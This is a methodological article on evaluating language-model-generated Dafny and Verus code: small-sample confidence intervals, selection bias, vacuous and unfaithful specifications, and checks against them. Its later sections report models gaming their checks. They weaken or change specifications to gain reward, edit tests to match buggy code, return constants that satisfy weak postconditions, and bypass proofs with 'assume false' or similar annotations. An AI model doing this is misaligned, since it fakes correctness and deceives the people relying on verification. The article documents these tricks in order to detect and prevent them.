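A model's true rate is the share of all similar problems that it would solve under the same rules. A 95% confidence interval is calculated with a method whose intervals contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated evaluations. For a score s on N tasks, the usual interval is s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/N).

That formula works badly for small N. For 10 of 11 it gives an interval of 74% to 108%. For 11 of 11 it gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never fail. A model with a true rate of 90% would solve all 11 tasks 31% of the time, and the interval would then miss the true rate. Overall, the supposed 95% interval would contain this model's true rate only 68% of the time.

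The Wilson interval avoids the problem. It includes every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, and it calculates the standard error from that possible rate instead of from the score. If the true rate were 62%, the standard error on 11 tasks would be about 15 points, so a score of 91% would be only just within reach. The lower end of the interval for 10 of 11 is therefore about 62%. The general formula, with z = 1.96, is:

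```
( s + z²/(2N) ± z × √( s(1−s)/N + z²/(4N²) ) ) / ( 1 + z²/N )
```

The last row of this table is GPT-4's best result from the early Dafny study by Misu and colleagues.

| Tasks solved | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 11 | 0% | 0–26% |
| 7 of 11 | 63.6% | 35–85% |
| 9 of 11 | 81.8% | 52–95% |
| 10 of 11 | 90.9% | 62–98% |
| 114 of 178 | 64.0% | 57–71% |

The intervals for 9 and 10 of 11 overlap almost completely. If Gemma had failed one more task, the two models would have tied. No score between 81.82% and 90.91% is possible on 11 tasks, so the decimal places add no information. With 178 tasks, the uncertainty is about seven points either way. Bursuc and colleagues report 82% for Dafny, nearly the same as 9 of 11, but their score comes from a set of 3,029 specifications, so the uncertainty is about two points at most.

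Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, the basis of the usual formula.) Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals captured the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results, also did badly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that treats all true rates as equally likely beforehand. For 10 of 11 the choice hardly matters, since the Bayesian interval is also about 62% to 98%. In Python, the SciPy library calculates the Wilson interval:

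```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest
binomtest(10, 11).proportion_ci(0.95, method="wilson")
```

The Wilson interval suits direct counts, but the estimator for independent attempts gives fractional task scores. With a few hundred tasks or more, an evaluator can calculate the standard error of the average score by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by √N, where N is the number of tasks. With fewer tasks, it is reasonable to put the average score into the Wilson formula instead, though the interval tends to be too wide because fractional scores vary less than zeros and ones with the same average.

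These intervals are also valid only if the tasks are independent draws from the problems of interest. Erfan and colleagues drew their 11 tasks at random from 60 problems chosen partly for their popularity on one contest site, so the interval doesn't measure how the models would do on, for example, operating-system code.

A score is also less certain when its tasks are related. If a benchmark contains five variants of one sorting problem, a model that fails one will probably fail the others, so the five provide less information than five unrelated problems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to adjust the standard error for such groups. On a reading test with several questions per passage, the adjustment tripled the standard error.

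### Attempts and tasks are separate sources of noise

A score can differ from the true rate for two reasons. The model may have been lucky on particular attempts, or the evaluator may have happened to choose easy tasks. For verify@1, with n attempts at each of N tasks, the variance of the score is

variance = (V + W/n) / N

V is the variance across tasks of p, a task's true success rate. W is the average of p(1 − p) across tasks, and it measures how unpredictable a single attempt is. Miller gives this formula, and Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive it in more detail in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

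More attempts reduce only the second term, whereas more tasks reduce both. Miller's example assumes that success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes V equal to 1/12 and W equal to 1/6. The standard error of the score, in percentage points, is then:

| Tasks | 1 attempt each | 5 attempts | 100 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 15.1 | 10.3 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| 60 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
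| 178 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

One attempt at each of 60 tasks gives a more precise score than unlimited attempts at 11. Erfan and colleagues seem to have run k = 1, 3 and 5 separately at five temperatures. For each model and prompt without repair, that makes 45 attempts at each of 11 tasks, or 495 in total. The same number of attempts would have covered all 60 tasks eight times at a single temperature. Under Miller's assumptions, that would have cut the standard error from about nine points to about four.

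Counting attempts as if they were tasks makes the score look more precise than it is. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each, and the average score was 48%. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 attempts as independent tasks gave 2.5. With more attempts, the incorrect figure kept shrinking while the correct one levelled off.

The first term matters only to readers who want to generalize to problems outside the benchmark, as most do. A company that cares only about the 11 functions it tested the model on can ignore V and reduce the remaining uncertainty as far as it likes by running more attempts.

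Miller advises against lowering the temperature to 0 to remove the noise within tasks. Suppose that at temperature 0 the model always gives whichever result, success or failure, was more likely at the original temperature. It then always succeeds on a task with p = 0.6 and always fails on one with p = 0.4. In the example with evenly spread success rates, V triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra attempts can't reduce it.

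The Dafny results are visibly noisy. Given only the description, at temperature 0.4, Gemma solved five tasks at k = 3 but three at k = 5. Given a signature, Qwen 3.6-35B solved two, three and seven tasks at k = 1, 3 and 5, all at temperature 0. If its output were deterministic, the three counts should have been equal. Unless the table contains errors, the number of solved tasks can therefore change by several even when the model and prompt stay the same.

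### What a large k hides

A larger k can shrink the difference between two models, as it did between GPT-4's prompts, because with more attempts most tasks are likely to be solved at least once. Suppose one model succeeds on each attempt with probability 0.4 and another with 0.6, on every task. They score 40% and 60% at k = 1, but 92% and 99% at k = 5, where the expected difference on 11 tasks is less than one task.

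*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of generating text with the same model. On HumanEval, two of these methods scored 72.5% and 58.4% with one attempt, but 90.5% and 90.3% with repeated attempts.

Milletarì and Kundu found the same pattern when they compared a Qwen model before and after further training, on about 500 simulated business tasks. Training raised the success rate at k = 1 by 4 to 15 points, depending on the type of business. At k = 5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at k = 20 it had almost disappeared. They conclude that training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve. The k = 20 results alone would barely have shown this improvement.

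The gap between models also narrowed in the Dafny study, but less sharply. Averaged over the five temperatures, GPT-OSS-120B with a signature led Qwen 3.5-9B by 53% to 27% at k = 1 and by 56% to 40% at k = 5, so its lead fell from 26 percentage points to 16. A repair loop that gives every model many more chances narrows such gaps further.

A large k is still the right choice for someone who will run many attempts and keep one that verifies. But the score then depends on the few tasks that remain hard, and a small benchmark may contain only one or two. The score at k = 1 is therefore worth reporting too.

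### Reporting the best of many results

Erfan and colleagues published the counts for every temperature, which makes it possible to see how much the choice of the best one raised the headline figures:

| Tasks solved out of 11 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4-31B, description with repair | 8 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9.0 (82%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, signature with repair | 7 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7.6 (69%) |
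| GPT-OSS-120B, signature, k = 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.2 (56%) |
| Qwen 3.5-9B, signature, k = 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 4.4 (40%) |

The headline scores of 91% and 82% are 9 and 13 points above the averages. Some of that difference may be a real effect of temperature, but the counts go up and down without a clear trend.

Choosing the best temperature also changed a conclusion. Erfan and colleagues call Qwen 3.5-9B the top performer with the signature prompt and take this as evidence that a signature can help small models outperform much larger ones. But it ranks first only because of its score of 8 at temperature 0.8, and GPT-OSS-120B did better at each of the other four temperatures. Qwen 3.5-9B's score of 8 was probably luck, because it solved only three tasks at the same temperature when it could also repair its programs.

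Comparing several models and reporting the winner has a similar effect. Suppose seven models all had a true success rate of 70%. Each would have an 11% chance of solving at least 10 of 11 tasks. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.887^7, or about 57%. The top scorer would solve 9.6 tasks on average, or 87%, even though all seven models were equally good.

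Real models attempt the same tasks and tend to fail on the same ones, which makes the best result less extreme. But the best result also comes from a choice among five temperatures and several prompts as well as seven models, which makes it more extreme. Luck cannot explain all of Gemma's lead, because with repair from the description alone, Gemma solved at least eight tasks at every temperature, while no other model ever solved more than six.

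An evaluator can avoid most of this bias by fixing the models, prompt, temperature, k and main comparison before seeing any results on the test tasks. Erfan and colleagues could have tuned the temperature on their 49 unused problems. If an evaluator identifies the best setting only after seeing the test results, running it on new tasks gives an unbiased score for it.

### Comparing models task by task

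Two models that attempt the same tasks can be compared more precisely than their separate intervals suggest. A task that both solve, or both fail, reveals nothing about which model is better. In this invented example, two models attempt the same 60 tasks:

| | B solves it | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A solves it** | 35 | 12 |
| **A fails** | 3 | 10 |

Model A solves 47 tasks (78%) and model B solves 38 (63%). If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1 to 31 points, so the models might be equally good. Pairing the results by task narrows the interval to between 3 and 27 points.

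Pairing helps because some tasks are hard for both models. Much of the noise from drawing hard or easy tasks then cancels out, whereas the unpaired calculation counts it in each score. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance because it requires no extra runs.

An exact sign test is an even simpler check for small benchmarks. In the example, the models' results differ on only 15 tasks, and A won 12 of them. If the models were equally good, each of those tasks would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur 3.5% of the time. `binomtest(12, 15).pvalue` calculates this probability. For an interval on the size of the difference, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing, because the standard paired interval is also too narrow when there are few tasks.

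Paired methods require data on which tasks each model solved, and the tables in the Dafny study give only totals. The totals are still enough to compare the two headline results. Since Gemma failed on only one task, GPT-OSS-120B can have solved at most one that Gemma did not. The tasks that only one model solved therefore split either 1 to 0 or 2 to 1, and neither split is evidence of a difference between the models.

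On 11 tasks, a sign test needs at least six tasks in one model's favor and none in the other's to reach the conventional 5% level. The smallest difference that can pass is therefore 55 points. An evaluator can work out before spending any money whether a benchmark is large enough for the comparison they have in mind. Miller gives a formula for the smallest true difference that a paired comparison would detect 80% of the time. With success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' rates on the same task, it gives:

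| Tasks | 1 attempt per model | 10 attempts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 55 points | 29 points |
| 60 | 23 points | 12 points |
| 178 | 14 points | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 3 points |

The row for 11 tasks is only approximate, because the formula relies on the central limit theorem. Miller calculates in an example that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 tasks, even with no noise within tasks. The correct number is about 727, because under the stated assumptions the variance of the difference is 1/12, not 1/9. The advice to use around 1,000 tasks is still reasonable, since real attempts add noise.

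Hand-written verification benchmarks will rarely be that large, given that NL2VC-60 took about six hours per problem. But if researchers publish every task's outcome, others can later make paired comparisons with new models or combine several small benchmarks. A published score should at least come with the raw count, such as "10 of 11" beside "90.91%", so that readers can see how few tasks it rests on.

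### What eleven tasks can show

Even a small study can show that a model anyone can run on their own hardware is able to produce a correct specification, program and proof from a long description, because one success is enough. But someone has to check that the specification is correct, so the missing uDebug counts matter more here than the number of tasks.

Very large effects also show up. GPT-OSS-120B went from solving 0 tasks to solving 9 when it received a signature and could repair its programs. Because it had solved none before, all nine changes were in the same direction. Under a sign test, the chance of that is 0.4% if the two setups were equally good. Choosing the best temperature does not explain the gain, since even the worst temperature gave seven tasks, for which the chance is 1.6%.

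The signature alone raised the count from 0 to 7, while repair without the signature left it at 0 at every temperature. The signature clearly helped, but the further rise from 7 to 9 when repair was added is too small to distinguish from noise on 11 tasks. Most of the model's failures without a signature were syntax errors, which suggests that it had trouble writing valid Dafny at all.

A score of zero is weaker evidence than a success. Four of the seven models solved none of the 11 tasks from the description alone without repair, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%.

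## Checking that there is a specification to prove

More tasks and attempts make a score more precise, but they don't help if the accepted programs had nothing to prove. If a method has no postconditions, Dafny accepts almost any code that runs safely. This is the simplest form of vacuous verification, and in some experiments most of the accepted programs passed this way.

### What Dafny still proves

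This version of `FindSmallest` returns the last element of the array instead of the smallest:

```dafny
method FindSmallest(s: array<int>) returns (min: int)
  requires s.Length > 0
{ min := s[s.Length - 1]; }
```

Dafny verifies the method because no `ensures` line restricts the result. It still checks that the array access is in bounds, which is why the method needs its `requires` line. It also checks for division by zero, loops and recursion that might never end, and calls that break another method's precondition. An accepted method with no postcondition will therefore finish without these errors, but it may return any integer.

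The missing postcondition shows up when other code calls the method. Dafny checks a call using only the called method's specification, so it could not prove that a call to find the smallest element of [1, 2, 3] returns 1, even if the method's body were correct. A test written as an `assert` in the calling code would fail to verify and expose the problem, but an `expect` would not, because Dafny checks `expect` statements only when the program runs.

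The line `ensures true` is no better than a missing postcondition. Dafny accepts it, and *Spec-Harness* (2026) reports that OpenJML, a verifier for Java, does too. An impossible precondition is worse. No array satisfies `requires s.Length < 0`, so Dafny would have no inputs to check and would accept even a method that divides by zero. The impossible precondition would cause an error only when other code tried to call the method.

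### How many accepted methods had postconditions

Misu and colleagues recognized this problem and counted the postconditions in the methods that Dafny had accepted. For GPT-4 with five attempts at each of the 178 tasks, the results were:

| Prompt | Accepted | Accepted with a postcondition | Share of tasks with an accepted postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 104 | 56 | 31.5% |
| Signature | 95 | 30 | 16.9% |
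| Retrieved examples | 114 | 114 | 64.0% |

Requiring a postcondition increases the lead of the prompt with retrieved examples over the plain prompt from 10 tasks to 58. The last column may be slightly low for the first two prompts, because the paper seems to count one method per task, and another accepted attempt at the same task could have had a postcondition.

Checking for any specification at all would have caught only 25 of the 48 accepted methods that had no postconditions under the plain prompt. The other 23 had a precondition, which restricts the inputs but not the result.

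The retrieved examples worked because each one stated the postconditions before the code, and GPT-4 followed the same steps. All of its unverified methods under this prompt had postconditions too. The other two prompts contained no example of a postcondition.

### A pipeline with 99% acceptance

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. It reproduces a pipeline from *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, 2025), designed for people who want Python code and never see any Dafny. A model writes a Dafny program and revises it until the verifier accepts it, then Dafny's compiler translates it into Python. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original prototype produced a candidate solution for 144 of HumanEval's 164 tasks, and 127 of these passed all the tests.

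Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 and took ten samples per problem on HumanEval and two other sets of Python problems:

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Of those accepted, had a postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Of those accepted, had a postcondition that refers to a separately defined specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

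(The 10.6% leaves out 26 samples that failed to compile to Python or to run in the test harness. With them it is 10.9%.)

Vempaty and colleagues emphasize the "roughly fortyfold" gap between acceptance and the last row. The row above it measures vacuity better, because a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification. Even by that measure, about nine in ten accepted samples had no postcondition.

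Much of the code was correct anyway. On HumanEval, 92.6% of the samples passed the basic tests. On LiveCodeBench, Dafny accepted 92.2% of the samples but only 55.2% passed the basic tests, so about 40% of the accepted programs either failed their tests or could not run.

The prompt probably explains the low number of postconditions. Li and colleagues' published instructions require a method signature, a description and a `Main` method with the test cases as `expect` statements. The worked example has no `ensures` line, and Vempaty and colleagues copied it word for word. They fault the practice of summarizing such a pipeline by its acceptance rate, not the pipeline itself, and say their experiment can't separate the effect of the prompt from other causes. The earlier Dafny study supports the prompt explanation, since GPT-4, a much older model, wrote a postcondition every time its examples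 contained one.

Li and colleagues intended the pipeline to use real specifications. Their introductory example, a variant of the Fibonacci sequence, has a postcondition that requires the result to equal a recursive definition. They also judged their prototype by its test results. The 1.9% is therefore not a measure of their system's quality, or of how well Opus 4.7 can write specifications.

Vempaty and colleagues also have a competing system, VCG, which keeps its specifications in separate files and enforces such references while it generates code. VCG scores 100% on the last row by design, whereas Li and colleagues' pipeline never adopted that convention. VCG needed the rule too. In an internal audit before its launch, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted broke the rule, although Vempaty and colleagues caution that this estimate still needs to be validated against the original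 records.

Samples with a postcondition passed their tests less often than samples without one, by 6.5 to 14 percentage points depending on the benchmark. The model may have written more postconditions for harder problems, so this doesn't show that writing them makes the code worse.

### The binding check

The last row of the table comes from what Vempaty and colleagues call the ensures-binding gate, or binding check. It works on the text of the program and does not run the solver, so it takes less than 10 milliseconds per component:

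1. Collect the method's `ensures` clauses. If there are none, reject the method.
2. List every predicate and function defined in the specification file and in any files it includes. (A predicate is a function that returns true or false.)
3. Find the names used in each `ensures` clause, ignoring variables introduced by `forall` or `exists`.
4. Accept the method if at least one clause uses at least one name from the list. Otherwise reject it.

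If a parser has already extracted the names, the rule fits in two lines of Python:

```python
def binding_check(clauses, spec_names):   # one set of names per ensures clause
    return any(names & spec_names for names in clauses)
```

The check makes two kinds of error, one of which is rejecting meaningful postconditions written directly in the method. For example, it rejects the original `FindSmallest` because neither of its two `ensures` lines uses a predicate from a separate file, even though together they allow exactly one answer for each array.

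It also accepts a named condition that is always true. Suppose the specification file contains the predicate below, and the model writes the method:

```dafny
predicate IsSmallest(s: array<int>, min: int) { true }

method FindSmallest(s: array<int>) returns (min: int)
  requires s.Length > 0
  ensures IsSmallest(s, min)
{ min := 0; }
```

The `ensures` clause uses a name from the specification file, so the method passes, although it always returns 0.

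The binding check is therefore useful mainly in a pipeline that always keeps specifications in separate files, where a missing reference is good evidence that something went wrong. For comparing different systems, it is fairer to count the accepted methods that have any postcondition and then test whether those postconditions are trivial.

### Using the verifier to find trivial specifications

The verifier itself can catch the named condition that is always true. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, give Verus two extra statements to prove about each generated specification. One is that the postcondition holds for every possible input and output, and the other is that no input satisfies the precondition. If Verus proves either statement, the specification is vacuous. In Dafny, a lemma with an empty body can do the same job for the postcondition:

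```dafny
lemma PostconditionIsTrivial(s: array<int>, min: int)
  ensures IsSmallest(s, min)
{ }
```

If Dafny accepts this lemma, `IsSmallest` is true of every number and every array, so it places no restriction on the method. If the lemma used the original postconditions of `FindSmallest` instead of `IsSmallest`, Dafny would reject it, as it should.

The test for postconditions does not assume the precondition, so it would miss `ensures s.Length > 0`, which only repeats the precondition. Adding the `requires` line to the lemma would catch that case too, but a separate check would first have to show that some input satisfies the precondition. If no input did, the lemma would hold for any postcondition.

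Wang and colleagues applied both tests to 7,081 accepted Verus programs with model-written specifications and found that only 104 (1.5%) had a vacuous specification. The systems that produced these programs were all set up to generate specifications, unlike the pipeline with 99% acceptance. Many of the other specifications were wrong in ways that neither test can detect.

Two of the systems in this average, both running GPT-4o, differed widely. AutoVerus had a higher acceptance rate than StarVerus (77.0% against 73.4%), but 12.6% of its postconditions were always true, compared with 0.4% for StarVerus. These two shares include programs that Verus rejected, so they can't be subtracted from the acceptance rates, but the gap between them is large enough to cast doubt on AutoVerus's lead. AutoVerus was built to prove specifications that someone else supplies, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt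 it to write its own.

### AxDafny's validity checks

Breen and colleagues check both the specifications in their benchmark and the programs that AxDafny submits. Before releasing their 250 contest problems, they looked for missing or trivially true postconditions and found none. They also had a language model compare each specification with the original problem, and they revised all 14 that it flagged. One early draft of a specification represented a set of chosen objects as a sequence but didn't prevent the same object from appearing twice.

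They then tried to verify programs that should fail. No placeholder implementation verified. They could also automatically generate a program that returned a constant or empty output in 234 cases, and none of those verified either. This check is an easy way to find very weak specifications. It would not catch the weak specification of `Largest`, which only requires the result to be at least as large as every element, because no constant is large enough for every array.

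During generation, each AxDafny submission has to pass four checks:

- The `requires` and `ensures` clauses from the original file must all still be present.
- The file must not contain `assume`, `{:axiom}`, `{:verify false}` or `{:extern}`, which make Dafny accept something without proof.
- Dafny must verify the file.
- A reviewer model must find no other form of cheating, such as a predicate rewritten so that it is always true.

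The second check is necessary because Dafny's usual output does not reveal the shortcut. After `assume false`, Dafny can prove anything, since every statement follows from a contradiction. In an example from Loughridge and colleagues, a program that contains `assume false` produces the message "3 verified, 0 errors", the same as a genuine proof.

The first check requires the original clauses to remain but allows new ones, so that the model can specify helper methods. As described, it would not stop a model from adding `requires false` to the main method, which would make every other clause vacuous, so the reviewer model would have to detect the addition.

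### Keeping a fixed specification fixed

When the evaluator supplies the specification, the most important safeguard is to stop the model from changing it. Otherwise, a model that cannot prove the original statement can prove an easier one. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in training, where a model can raise its reward "by changing the question". It can weaken a postcondition, or strengthen a precondition until it excludes the difficult inputs. A model can do the same in a repair loop.

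Models also do this with ordinary tests. When Li and colleagues told a model that its Python code had failed the tests in the prompt, the model sometimes introduced a new bug and changed the tests to match.

Ma and colleagues require the submitted specification to match the original exactly, so a submission that adds a precondition also fails. They also set the rewards so that cheating never scores higher than an honest partial proof. A complete proof of the original specification scores between 2 and 3 points, and an honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only because the model changed the specification scores between −1 and 0, and one that relies on an unproved assumption scores −2 or less.

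Comparing clauses may not be enough, because a specification also depends on the definitions it uses. A model could leave `ensures IsSmallest(s, min)` untouched and change the body of `IsSmallest` to `true`. It is safer not to let the model return the specification at all. Bursuc and colleagues have the model fill in marked gaps, and a script inserts its text into the original file. The model could still open a comment in one gap and close it in a later one, which would turn the specification in between into a comment. The researchers checked for this and did not find it in their experiments.

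Tasks that ask only for proof annotations need the same protection for the code, since a model could replace a difficult algorithm with one that is easier to verify. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) uses a program that compares the model's version with the original and blocks any change to the logic.

A specification that the model cannot change may still be too weak. The models that Tan trained exploited weak specifications even though the reward already excluded solutions that changed clauses or used some common ways to bypass the proof. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the only postcondition was `result >= 0`, and a model satisfied it by returning 0. The tests for trivial postconditions would not flag this one, because it rules out negative numbers, but checking whether a constant output satisfies it would.

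Benchmarks can contain vacuous specifications too. *ExVerus* (2026) found that many tasks in a set translated from Dafny to Verus had preconditions and postconditions that were always true. A language model judged each task five times, and a majority vote left 67 usable tasks.

Which checks to run, and when, depends on who writes the specification:

| Check | Evaluator supplies the specification | Model writes the specification |
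|---|---|---|
| There is at least one postcondition | Once per task, before the evaluation | Every accepted attempt |
| The postcondition is not always true, and some input satisfies the precondition | Once per task | Every accepted attempt |
| A constant or empty output does not verify | Once per task, unless a constant is the right answer | Every accepted attempt, with the same exception |
| The specification and its definitions are unchanged | Every attempt | Does not apply |
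| There are no unproved assumptions | Every attempt | Every attempt |
| Binding check | Unnecessary if the specification is unchanged | Only if the pipeline keeps specifications in separate files |

An attempt that fails any of these checks should count as a failure in verify@k, even if the verifier accepted it. The evaluator should repair or remove any task that fails a check before running any model. Reporting how many accepted attempts failed the checks is also useful. Tan uses "hack rate" for the share of accepted attempts that changed the specification or bypassed the proof. Missing and trivial postconditions need a separate count, because leaving out a postcondition is not cheating if the model was never asked for one.

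## Checking that the specification says what was asked

A specification that is neither missing nor trivial can still describe the wrong program. This Dafny method should sort an array:

```dafny
method Sort(a: array<int>)
  modifies a                                        // may change the array
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
{
  for i := 0 to a.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] == 0
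  { a[i] := 0; }
}
```

The postcondition requires the array to be sorted, but doesn't require it to keep its original elements. Dafny therefore accepts a method that overwrites the whole array with zeros. Adding `ensures multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))` would rule this out by requiring every value to occur as often after the call as before it.

The postcondition of `Sort` is weak, meaning that it allows some wrong results as well as the right one. A specification can also be wrong and exclude the right result. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) describes an example in which the task was to write a method that removes every element that has a duplicate. GPT-4 instead specified a method that keeps one copy of each value. For [1, 2, 2, 3], the correct result is [1, 3], but the specification requires [1, 2, 3]. Dafny would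 therefore reject a correct program and accept one that makes the same mistake as the specification.

Both examples lack specification fidelity, meaning that the formal specification does not capture what the user asked for. The verifier cannot detect this because it is not given the request.

### What two reviewers found

In the early Dafny study, Misu and colleagues judged fidelity by having two of them independently read the accepted methods and rate the postconditions strong, weak or wrong. A strong postcondition had to capture the possible results precisely. One postcondition they rated weak, from a method for interleaving three sequences, specified little more than the length of the result.

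The reviewers' agreement was 93.91%, measured by Cohen's kappa. Kappa discounts the agreement that two people would reach by chance, so the share of methods to which they gave the same label was at least that high. They settled the remaining cases by discussion. The table shows the results for five attempts at each of the 178 tasks:

| Model and prompt | Accepted (verify@5) | No postcondition | Weak | Wrong | Strong |
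|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain | 104 (58%) | 48 | 15 | 7 | 34 (19%) |
| GPT-4, signature | 95 (53%) | 65 | 9 | 3 | 18 (10%) |
| GPT-4, retrieved examples | 114 (64%) | 0 | 3 | 8 | 103 (58%) |
| PaLM-2, retrieved examples | 52 (29%) | 0 | 3 | 14 | 35 (20%) |

Retrieved examples raised GPT-4's verify@5 score by only six percentage points over the plain prompt, but they tripled the number of results with strong postconditions. The signature prompt scored only five points below the plain prompt on verify@5 but produced about half as many results with strong postconditions.

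Counting strong postconditions also changes the comparison between models. GPT-4 with the plain prompt had twice the verify@5 of PaLM-2 with retrieved examples, but the two produced almost the same number of methods with strong postconditions.

The retrieved examples led GPT-4 to write postconditions more often and also improved their quality. Among accepted methods with a postcondition, 61% had a strong one with the plain prompt, compared with 90% with the examples.

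### Verified code that fails its tests

Reading every specification takes too long for a large evaluation. A cheaper signal is whether verified code fails hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues measured this on their own system, VCG, which enforces the binding check and so never ships a component without a postcondition. VCG writes and verifies Dafny, then compiles it to Rust. They ran it ten times on each of 208 short programming problems (MBPP-Rust) and 687 LeetCode problems from VeriContest:

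| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest, LeetCode part |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Fully verified but failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

A weak or wrong specification is an obvious explanation for these failures, but Vempaty and colleagues point out that there are others:

- Dafny's compiler may have translated the program into Rust incorrectly.
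- The wrapper that passes test inputs to the program may have altered them.
- The system may have combined separately verified components in the wrong way.
- The expected answer in the test may be wrong.
- The program may have exceeded a limit on time or memory.

They did not sort the failures by cause, so 11% and 15% are not rates of faulty specifications. The true rates could even be higher, because a model can write correct code under a weak specification. If the body of `Sort` were a real sorting algorithm, the method would pass every test, but its postcondition would still allow an array of zeros. Finding such cases requires testing the specification itself.

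### Post2Exe: running the postcondition

A postcondition answers a yes-or-no question about an input and an output, so an evaluator can test it without running the code. Xie and colleagues built a tool called Post2Exe to do this for VeriContest. The procedure has three steps:

1. Translate the postcondition into a Rust program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false.
2. Run it on valid inputs paired with right outputs, which come from a trusted solution. If it returns false for any of them, the postcondition excludes a right answer.
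3. Run it on valid inputs paired with wrong outputs. If it returns true for any of them, the postcondition is too weak.

For `Sort` and the input [3, 1, 2], the postcondition should accept [1, 2, 3] and reject both [3, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 4]. But it accepts [1, 2, 4], which exposes the missing requirement.

The wrong outputs come from three sources. A language model writes five subtly broken versions of the solution, a mutation tool makes small edits to the code, and a script alters correct outputs directly, for example by adding 1 to a number. The median problem has 2,610 wrong outputs.

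Xie and colleagues first used Post2Exe on their own reference specifications, after at least two experts had reviewed each problem. Of the 854 postconditions it could translate, it found 60 (about 7%) that were incomplete and that the reviewers had missed. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a value in a sorted array, or −1 for both if the value is absent, but its postcondition accepted −9 and −8.

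Vempaty and colleagues applied the same check to the 1,316 LeetCode samples that VCG had fully verified and that had passed their tests. Only 535 (41%) passed the check. To pass, these samples also needed a precondition equivalent to the reference, so some of the other 781 may have failed for that reason. Even so, the result shows that passing tests is weak evidence that a specification is correct. Of all 6,870 samples, 22.5% were fully verified, but only 7.8% also passed both their tests and the specification checks.

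Post2Exe has two main limitations. First, it could not translate 152 of VeriContest's 1,006 postconditions, in some cases because they make statements about infinitely many values. It failed on 5.3% of the postconditions for easy LeetCode problems and 18.0% for hard ones, so it covers hard tasks least well. Manual review of the 152 found another 13 incomplete postconditions. Second, Post2Exe has difficulty with problems that have several right answers, because altering one right answer can produce another. According to Serbanuta and colleagues, VeriContest's evaluation left out 61 problems because each needed its own program to judge the outputs.

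### Where the wrong outputs come from

The quality of such a check depends on its wrong outputs. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) takes many of its wrong outputs from human contestants. Its 581 problems come from Codeforces, where contestants can "hack" a rival's solution by submitting an input that breaks it. If the solution gives a wrong answer, that input and answer become a realistic test. Inputs that the site rejects as invalid are used to test the precondition.

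GPT-5.3 Codex wrote specifications that accepted all the valid inputs and correct outputs for 77% of the problems. When the specifications also had to reject the invalid inputs and wrong outputs, the figure fell to 58%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, it fell from 82% to 78%. Ordinary test suites contain only valid inputs and correct outputs, so testing specifications against them can make a model look much better than it is.

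The same study gives two reasons not to rely on indirect evidence:

- **Correct code.** Agarwal and colleagues examined 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a faulty specification. The model solved 153 of them in Python. A model's ability to solve a problem is therefore weak evidence that it can specify it.
- **A language model's judgment.** When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be faulty.

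Xie and colleagues call a specification "sound" if it accepts every right answer and "complete" if it rejects every wrong answer. Agarwal and colleagues use the two words the other way round. Evaluators can avoid confusion by reporting separate counts for "rejects a right answer" and "accepts a wrong answer".

### Lahiri's symbolic tests

Some postconditions cannot run as code, but the verifier can still evaluate them on a particular example. Lahiri replaces the body of a Dafny method with one that fixes the input to the values from a test and assigns the expected output. Dafny should be able to prove the postconditions. Lahiri's script then substitutes up to five altered outputs, one at a time, and Dafny should reject each one. The share it rejects, averaged over the tests, is the specification's completeness score.

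Lahiri tried this on the 153 Dafny programs that Misu and colleagues had released, and the script could handle 64 of them. The scores mostly agreed with the manual labels. Specifications labeled "strong" usually scored above 0.66, and those labeled "weak" scored below it.

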